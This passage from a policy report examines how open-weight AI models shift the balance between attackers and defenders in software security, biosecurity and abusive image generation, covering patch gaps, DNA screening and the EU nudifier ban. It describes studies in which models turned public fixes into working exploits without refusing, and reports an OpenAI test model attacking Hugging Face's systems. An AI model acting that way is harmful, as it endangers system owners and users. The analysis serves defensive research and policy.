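The figures for Glasswing's partners are larger and harder to check. The Hacker News reports that the programme uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The totals count flaws found and don't show how many the partners have fixed in their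 own products. Cornelißen notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch such flaws without any public record.

ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone, and even more in the first half of May. A Microsoft manager told engineers they were in "a mad dash" because the model was finding flaws faster than they could patch them. The company was working towards May 31, which another manager described as the day the rest of the world was considered to have caught up. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 almost three months later, so Microsoft had more time than it had planned for. ProPublica doesn't report how many of the SharePoint flaws Microsoft had fixed by then.

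Mozilla has published more about its repairs than most organizations. By early March it had fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). With Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts Mozilla's total for April at 423 security fixes, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla increased its monthly rate of repair about fourteenfold, while some open-source maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down its reports. Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates straight to users.

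Through Daybreak, OpenAI gives approved defenders similar access to its models. jyn says Daybreak and Glasswing have "done a lot of good" across companies, foundations and governments, but this judgement can't be compared with a count of repaired flaws.

Both companies can give maintainers model time more easily than extra hours. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, after $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. It also mentions support for two joint efforts to coordinate fixes, Akrites and Gold Eagle. Credits could pay for drafting and testing patches, but if projects spend them on more scans, the backlog will grow.

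In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that although Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Installing fixes within the lead time

Defence stays ahead across all software only if closed models find flaws, and users install the fixes, before an open-weight model can find the same flaws. An invented example shows which delays matter most.

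Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a company's hospital software on its first day. The company releases 150 fixes a month. Four in five hospitals install each fix one month after its release, and the rest never install any. An equally capable open-weight model arrives after five months. By then, hospitals that update have the fixes from the first four months, which is 600. The average across all hospitals is 480. In general:

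$$F = s \times \min\big(N,\; r\,(L - d)\big)$$

$F$ is the average number of flaws fixed per hospital when the open model arrives. $N$ is the number of flaws found, $r$ is the number of fixes released each month, $L$ is the lead time in months, $d$ is the delay before installation, and $s$ is the share of hospitals that install updates.

| Change to the invented example | Flaws fixed in the average hospital |
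|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| The model finds 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000 | 480 |
| Hospitals install fixes after two weeks instead of a month | 540 |
| Every hospital installs updates | 600 |
| The lead time is seven months instead of five | 720 |
| The company releases 300 fixes a month instead of 150 | 800 |

Finding more flaws makes no difference here because the company has already found more than it can fix. Doubling the repair rate helps most, even more than two extra months of lead time. The order could change with different numbers. For example, if the company had already fixed everything, only better installation of the fixes would help.

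Both sides of this calculation also change. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lead of four to seven months for recent models, but the next closed model will find flaws that the last one missed. More fixes also mean more work for the people who install them. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A hospital that tests each update before installing it may fall behind even if every supplier repairs its software.

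The average also doesn't reflect how attacks work, because an attacker may need only one of the 400 flaws left in a hospital that updates. A hospital that doesn't update has even more. Companies therefore fix the most dangerous flaws first, as Microsoft did. But models such as Mythos can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, a technical adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that Microsoft's approach "may be underpricing risks". Microsoft replied that it has long considered such combinations when assessing vulnerabilities.

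Attackers never use most known flaws. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic. That count covers only published flaws and attacks that somebody noticed, but it is a good reason not to treat all 37,966 candidates as future break-ins. The number may be low because the flaws weren't very useful or because fixes arrived in time, and the repair work has achieved much more if the fixes are the reason.

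### When a published fix helps attackers

A fix shows attackers which lines of code changed. By comparing the old and new versions, they can work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't updated. So for each flaw, users need to receive the fix before an attacker can build an exploit from it:

$$G < E$$

Here $G$ is the patch gap, the time from when the fix becomes public until it reaches users, and $E$ is the time an attacker takes to turn the fix into an exploit.

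This used to favour defenders, because experts took a long time to read a patch in this way. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and in 2023 a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw appeared about two weeks after the fix. In 2020, the security company Mandiant analysed 25 such flaws and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much AI shortens $E$ in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They used 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The fixes were released a median of 19 days after becoming public, which is fast by industry standards. Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. It first had to write a file that crashed only the unfixed version, then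 turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file the program couldn't normally access.

Mythos Preview produced working crashes for 14 of the 18 fixes. It built its first exploit in under an hour, when Mozilla's release of the corresponding fix was 18 days away, and it built eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

Defenders did not meet the condition for those eight flaws, because the median gap of 19 days is 38 times as long as the 12 hours Mythos Preview needed to build exploits for all eight. The model built no exploit for the other ten within the limits of the test.

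The study's task was easier than a real attack because the models didn't have to pick out the security fixes from Mozilla's ordinary code changes, and they attacked the JavaScript component on its own. Firefox runs websites inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what malicious code can reach. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that to take over the browser, an attacker has to combine a flaw inside the sandbox with another that lets them escape it. Also, few people outside Anthropic and its partners could use a model as strong as Mythos Preview in June.

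### The Firefox and Chrome experiments

Four months later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a test of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The team at Epoch AI gave the model all of Firefox and only the information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything except opening the page.

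| Part of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Versions tested | Six, released between September 17 and October 26 |
| Versions compromised | All six |
| Time | 12 hours for the fastest attempt, with a limit of 48 |
| Computing cost per successful attack | About $1,000 |
| Total spending on Firefox, including set-up and early tests | More than $100,000 |
| Refusals or blocks by any provider | None |
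| The same kind of attack on Chrome | No success, after about $100,000 |

In a real attack, such a page could also have stolen saved passwords and the files that keep people logged in to websites.

Epoch spent most of its money learning how to run the attack and building a realistic offline copy of the environment, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone with $1,000 could have attacked Firefox. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this work too. But a group that had already paid for it could attack the next version for about $1,000, far less than it would take to deter most criminal groups.

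The team told GLM-5.3 that it was taking part in a security exercise, but the team's requests otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. The model never refused, so nobody had to remove its refusal behavior.

The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw that let the model get around Firefox's normal protections. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder. Chaining flaws together gives attackers more ways to use minor weaknesses, but it also means defenders can stop an attack at more than one point.

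The failure against Chrome shows that the method doesn't work on every browser. In earlier tests, GLM-5.3 could take control of V8, Chrome's JavaScript component, on some tasks when it ran alone, so Chrome's other defences may have stopped the attack. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the method might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later, as a candidate.

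In Anthropic's study, Xiao and colleagues measured how many of 18 fixes a model could exploit. Epoch's study tested something narrower, whether GLM-5.3 could exploit at least one of the fixes waiting for each release, and let the model choose which. This is closer to what an attacker would do, since an attacker needs only one working exploit, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could exploit most of Mozilla's fixes.

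Together, the studies also show that lead time provides less protection than its length suggests. An open-weight model may be months behind at finding unknown flaws, but when a stronger model finds a flaw, the fix can become public and leave the weaker model with much less searching to do. Glasswing and Daybreak therefore give attackers some help whenever a fix becomes public long before users receive it.

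### Shortening the patch gap

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose that fixes become public at random times, ship in the next weekly release and reach every user as soon as they ship. An attacker who needs two days to turn a public fix into an exploit could still finish before the release for 71% of fixes, and one who needs 12 hours could do so for 93%. With daily releases, the two-day attacker would always be too late, but the 12-hour attacker could still finish in time for half of the fixes.

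Mozilla could keep a fix private until the version containing it is ready, so that attackers can't study the fix before users can install it. Ament and colleagues recommend this, along with moving fixes from test versions to the main release more quickly. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them, since publishing the fixes together reveals all the flaws needed for the attack. However, volunteers on open-source projects can't review or test a fix that is kept private.

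It also stops working at release. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but Xiao and colleagues gave their models the compiled programs from before and after 21 fixes. Mythos Preview turned eight of the fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. In its advisories, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of them.

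Installation then becomes the weak point. Windows Autopatch manages updates for businesses and is probably faster than most such services. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits in Anthropic's test before any device received the update. Firefox downloads fixes in the background, but the user still has to restart the browser. Companies could force restarts sooner, but a faulty update could then break many machines before anyone noticed.

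The usual 90 days of secrecy also seem long once many people have capable models. jyn argues for shorter periods because an attacker can probably find any flaw that a defender can. Shorter periods put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. They make sense for a company like Mozilla, but for a project run by two volunteers they might only mean that the details come out before the fix.

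Developers can try to prevent flaws instead of patching them one by one. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors, and adding protections that make whole types of exploit fail. This takes longer than patching, and some flaws will remain, but a single change can prevent many flaws that users would otherwise have to patch before attackers exploited them.

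The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's argument that attackers have an advantage when they can spend months finding one flaw that automated tools miss, and lose it once "all discoveries" are cheap. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

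### Systems that rarely or never get updates

Many hospital machines can't be updated as quickly as Firefox. Medical devices may depend on a manufacturer for every update, and factories and power companies often allow changes only during planned maintenance. Some cheap internet-connected devices never get updates. Xiao and colleagues expect these systems to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, since known flaws have historically done most of their harm where patching is slow.

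Finding more flaws can leave the owners of such systems worse off, because publishing a fix makes the flaw much easier for attackers to find, while old machines that don't get the fix remain vulnerable. jyn gives the example of a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012 and gains nothing from a newly patched version of Linux.

For these systems, the aim is to keep attackers from reaching the flaw or to limit what they can do with it. Owners can disconnect a machine from the internet, separate it from the rest of the network, and restrict what each account can do. Anthropic's advice also includes safer default settings, multifactor login and detailed logs. Backups also help if staff have practised restoring them. A hospital with an unpatchable scanner could allow it to communicate only with the server that stores its images, so that an infected office computer can't reach it. These measures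 don't depend on a patch arriving in time, but every connection the hospital leaves open for convenience weakens them.

The organisations with the oldest equipment often have the least money to do this. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October, offers some of them models and on-site engineers. jyn wants governments to fund the repairs, especially for hospitals and local authorities, and to set deadlines based on risk. jyn considers the existing federal order, Executive Order 14409, insufficient because it is voluntary and unfunded. jyn argues that "findings are getting very cheap; the fixes are not", so public money would help a hospital more if it paid for an engineer or a new scanner than for another list of flaws.

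### Defenders using open-weight models

Defenders also benefit when a model like GLM-5.3 becomes available. Earlier GLM models were already useful for security work. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared several open-weight models with Claude Opus at finding bugs. The open-weight models trailed on harder programs, but a good harness (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. A company that can't get access to Mythos could therefore do much of the same work by improving its harness.

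Open models also let defenders avoid the filters on hosted models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary customers and 46 for those with Defense Access. For customers with Red Team Access, it blocked none and completed 34. A hospital's security team that hasn't passed the checks for Red Team Access might get more help from an open model, including with routine work such as confirming that a flaw is real.

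Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in this way to help defend itself when a model that OpenAI was testing attacked its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated. One successful defence by a technology company with its own AI experts is weak evidence about what a typical hospital could do. But it shows that a team can use an open model under pressure, when waiting for a provider to approve its account might take too long.

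Some companies build open models for defence. Cisco, for example, has released the weights of Antares, a family of models that search code for vulnerabilities. Attackers can use these models too, but a company can run them on its private code without sending that code to anyone else. It could also scan each new version of its software before release, when fixing a flaw doesn't require a public patch or any action by customers.

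Many organisations can afford the hardware. jyn estimates that GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version, runs on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000. A hospital would probably spend more on employing someone to check the model's findings, ask the supplier for a fix and arrange to take the affected system offline while the fix is installed.

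## Defending against biological misuse and abusive images

A software company can fix a flaw by sending an update to every machine that runs the program, but no update can make people immune to a new virus. A better image model also can't protect someone whose photograph is already online, because the attacker can keep using the old model. Defenders in both fields have to work around weaknesses they can't fix, using measures such as checking who buys DNA or getting websites to remove abusive images quickly.

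People already use open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who never agreed to it. But in biology, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, were still predicting in October how a first major attack might happen, so estimates of the risk rest on tests and trials.

### What open models will answer

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and counted how often it fully complied. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Published jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

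CAISI tested the American models as publicly hosted services, with any filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, with only its refusal training as a safeguard. The comparison fairly represents what each kind of user encounters, but it doesn't show that Z.ai's refusal training is worse.

The biology test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts as a failed safeguard even if it would mislead an attacker. But CAISI's science tests suggest that GLM-5.2 is usually right about general science. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On harder olympiad problems it scored 74.5%, while the American models scored between 79% and 83%. An open model can be months behind closed models at hacking and still nearly match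 them in textbook science, so keeping closed models secure does little to limit access to that knowledge.

### Knowledge or laboratory skill

Biologists and security researchers disagree about what stops most people from making a biological weapon. Some think the main obstacle is knowledge, which models readily supply, while others think it is laboratory skill, which takes months of practice and failed experiments to acquire. Two studies from early 2026 give each side some support.

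*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, tested people without biology training on written and computer-based problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory in which 153 novices attempted a series of harmless tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Half could use language models as well as the internet. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When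 the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so models may have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a lot.

Together, the studies suggest that models in 2025 improved novices' knowledge much more than their practical ability. The laboratory result is the better guide to the danger because an attacker has to produce something that works, but it is over a year old, and models have since improved a great deal. Few participants in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on completing the whole series. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who may gain more from a model because they can act on its advice.

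The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed, which suggests that skill matters. A model may be able to teach some of that skill. In 2025 SecureBio tested models on practical questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Virologists had written the questions so that the answers would be hard to look up. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

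The disagreement is now mostly about whether a novice can use that kind of help in the laboratory. The novice has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the correction. A model that can see the experiment through a camera, or direct laboratory equipment itself, would leave less for the person to do. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would do more to resolve the disagreement than another written test. OpenAI's evaluation of a maliciously trained gpt-oss had the same limit as a written test, because it measured answers and not laboratory work.

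### Models trained on genes and proteins

Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new proteins for medicines. In 2025 a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 that worked. The team were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, so these models probably help skilled groups more than novices.

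Evo 2's developers left viral genomes out of its training data and reported that the model was close to useless at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, while it kept its other abilities. Fine-tuning can restore part of the missing ability. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that removing a whole scientific field from the training data can produce a durable safeguard, but removing a niche topic has not.

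An attacker who wants to undo the filter can use genetic sequences from shared databases, rather than having to collect expert text as they would for a language model. Biologists have published sequences in these databases for decades because vaccine and disease research depend on them. Some researchers therefore want to restrict new experimental data that links sequences to dangerous properties, while leaving most biological data open. This could limit future models, but data that is already public would remain available.

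### Where biological defences can act

An attacker with a capable model still needs materials, a place to work, and a population that can't respond in time. Defenders can act on each of these. The times in the table are rough estimates, based mostly on how long similar measures have taken before.

| Defence | What it does | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Stops a supplier from making dangerous sequences for someone with no good reason to have them | Minutes to days per order; a year or more for a new legal duty |
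| Laboratory controls | Limit who can hold dangerous organisms and how they handle them | Months to years, through licences, inspections and training |
| Disease detection | Finds an outbreak early, through hospital reports or tests of waste water | Days per result; months to years to build a network |
| Protective equipment | Reduces infection even before anyone has identified the organism | Days from a stockpile; months if factories have to expand |
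| Vaccines | Protect people against a known organism | About 11 months for Covid-19; an international target of 100 days |

Vaccines are too slow to be the only response. If infections double every week, the number after $t$ days is

$$I(t) = I_0 \times 2^{t/7}$$

where $I_0$ is the number when the response starts. After 100 days without other measures, infections would be about 20,000 times as numerous. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour, but the calculation shows why early detection and protective equipment matter so much. Noticing the same outbreak two weeks sooner would cut $I_0$ to a quarter.

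Vaccines also take time to reach people after they are authorised. Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, but by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. This delay resembles the patch gap in software, except that health workers have to reach every person.

Good respirators and better ventilation work against many airborne organisms, including ones that a model designed, whereas a software patch fixes one flaw. A country that buys such equipment has to replace old stock, but it does not have to buy new equipment each time a stronger model appears.

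### Rules on DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it chemically. Researchers used such DNA to build poliovirus in 2002. Companies screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), American screening has grown since 2002 through a series of reactions by the government and private companies.

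Screening DNA synthesis blocks only part of the route to recreating a known pathogen, since synthesis supports one of two major steps, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Screening is still an attractive control because it doesn't depend on which model an attacker used. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for stricter screening for this reason, as the barrier to expert knowledge falls.

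Order screening is one part of biological defence that companies can patch like software. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some screening programs missed. The team warned suppliers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update doesn't help when an order goes to a company that doesn't screen.

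American law leaves this gap open. A 2024 White House framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but a May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would cover every company that sells to American customers, and that auditors would test the companies' screening by trying to defeat it.

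The bill would also require companies to verify customers' identities and support a way to recognise orders split between suppliers, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. The bill describes screening as a "short-term risk mitigation measure" while the government prepares a wider strategy, according to Congress Docket.

In April, AIP's page on the bill listed no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Even if it became law in December, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. If open models catch up in biology as quickly as they have in hacking, at least one more round of them would come out before screening became mandatory.

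### What investigators have found about image models

Open image models are a harder problem for defenders, because the models attackers already have are good enough. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and other investigators, report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The IWF, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts have also found models altered to depict real victims of past abuse.

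People commonly alter models in the same way to depict adults. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate specific people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many of the variants were labelled for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

These copies are very hard to remove. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model from 2022, has about a billion weights and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images in a collection of web images that developers had used to train such models. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless the models had safeguards. Runway took its copy off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had already uploaded their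 own copies.

Stronger defences make old models less useful for attacking software, but not for making abusive images. An open-weight model from 2022 finds few flaws in today's Firefox because Mozilla has fixed the ones it could find. Someone can still use an image model from the same year to turn a photograph taken this morning into an abusive image.

Many users upload a photograph to a "nudifier", a website that returns a fake nude and sometimes uses an open model to make it, rather than running a model themselves. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a test of ten such sites. To avoid harming anyone, the testers uploaded a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected it for its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent the pictures to a model labelled as Alibaba's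 open-weight Qwen.

The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming consent. Because the person in the test picture was invented, the test can't prove that the sites would accept a real victim's photograph. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or create a legal way to test the sites with photographs that volunteers donate.

### Finding and removing images

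Websites can detect a known abuse image by its perceptual hash, a short code calculated from its visual pattern. Unlike the file hashes that identify model weights, a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. Victims can also have a private image hashed and the hash shared with participating sites, which block matches without seeing the original. But an AI-generated image is new, so the first site to receive it has no hash to match. Classifiers can flag new images but make more mistakes than hash matching, and police then have to work out whether a real child is in danger.

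Removal also happens only where someone looks. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Manipulated images of eight women were live. For 22 members, results placed a nudifier next to their biography or official portrait. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that had gone offline. These groups overlap, and some of the pages may never have held an image, so "one in six women MEPs" measures exposure more than finished pictures.

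American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues write that EU law sets no fixed deadline and relies on victims to find and report the material. Its strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, but much of the material is on small sites abroad. The researchers recommend that search engines drop a whole domain once authorities seize it, and that hosts and payment companies share responsibility. With a shorter deadline, fewer people would see an image, but someone who saved it could still post it again.

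### The EU ban

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from supplying a system if it is intended to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training and filters.

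Suppliers have to prepare for foreseeable attempts to get past their safeguards "without significant technical modification", and that phrase is the most important one for open-weight models. If removing a model's refusals with a published tool counts as a significant modification, a developer is mainly responsible for how the model behaves as released. If it doesn't, few open image models could comply. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

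Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the altered system. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would hinder free research and leave the market to a few large companies. The compromise is reasonable when the person who altered the model is known, but on a file-sharing network that person is usually anonymous.

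The EU also expects less from developers once copies of a model have been released. When people get around a safeguard, the supplier must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the EU gives open-source releases as an example. For an open model, that may mean little more than fixing the next version and asking sites to remove the old one.

Private use is another weak point. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the AI Act exempts individuals from its duties for users when their activity is purely personal. Running an altered model at home therefore seems to be mainly a matter for criminal law, which already prohibits child abuse material. The Act's exemption for open-source software, by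 contrast, does not cover banned practices.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000. Collecting even that could be difficult if it has no staff or assets in the EU.

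Nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still online when the EU's ban began. The one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. A first-day count can't show whether the ban will work, but Die Grünen complained in *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) that Austria had not named an authority to enforce it.

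Regulators can more easily reach the companies that send users to nudifiers. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It was also examining a report that Hugging Face gives access to tools for making abusive images (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Pressure on these companies could make abuse much less convenient for a schoolchild with a phone, but it will do less to stop an offender who already has the model.

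### How the defences compare with software repair

| | Software | Biology | Abusive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Suppliers write fixes and owners install them | DNA companies, laboratories, health services and governments | Websites, search engines, app stores, police and regulators |
| How fast protection spreads | Days for a browser, years for some medical devices | Days for stockpiled equipment, months for vaccines, years for new rules | Hours or days for a known image, with no general protection against new ones |
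| Whether anyone can reverse the harm | Owners can restore systems but can't take back stolen data | Health services can stop an outbreak but can't restore lives | Sites can delete copies but can't erase private ones or undo the abuse |
| What an old open model can still do | Less, as owners fix the flaws it can find | Depends on outside defences more than on the model's age | Almost everything it could do when released |

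The value of delaying the next open model therefore differs by field. A software company can use four months to release permanent fixes. In biology, four months is too short to pass most new laws but long enough to buy respirators or extend waste-water testing. A longer delay could be very valuable there because one successful attack might kill people far from its target. For abusive images, the time when a delay would have helped passed years ago. Developers can still keep newer models from making the abuse easier, but the sites that supply the tools and spread the pictures have to provide most of the protection for victims.

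## Judging whether attack or defence has gained since August 2026

Since April, people have been predicting what would happen if criminals got a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August, comes close. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the hosting company Donweb. Attackers have been able to download it for a little over three months, long enough to check some of the predictions.

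### The warnings and the reply

Anthropic wrote in April that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users, the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to get unknown flaws in nearly all software, and predicted "chaos". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites these statements as examples of language ranging from reasonable to exaggerated.

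On September 4, after the release of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, jyn (2026) wrote in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that the software industry had about twelve months to do so. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that many people at a small conference in mid-October expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Some worried that people would have to assume an attacker controlled any online phone.

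Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued the opposite on October 6. Lambert wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". In Lambert's view, attacks would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden jump. GLM-5.3 had by then been out for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed.

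A run of serious security disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed two weeks later. On October 30 Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. An earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, had already accepted that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier fears about open models.

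By then both sides expected more attacks and disagreed mostly about how severe they would be. Lambert's claim about April is also harder to test because Glasswing's partners had nearly five months to repair software before GLM-5.3's weights came out. An autumn with few attacks could mean that Mythos was never very dangerous, or that repairs made during the delay prevented attacks.

Several parties to this argument have something to gain from it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell cyber defence as well as closed models. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, expect AI companies to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, and accuse these companies of "creating the disease, and selling the vaccine". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI spending. Hugging Face, which defends open models, also hosts them. Lambert has long defended open models in public,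 so a mild outcome would help Lambert's reputation.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language used on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. On October 21 its developers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run their own code on such a server.

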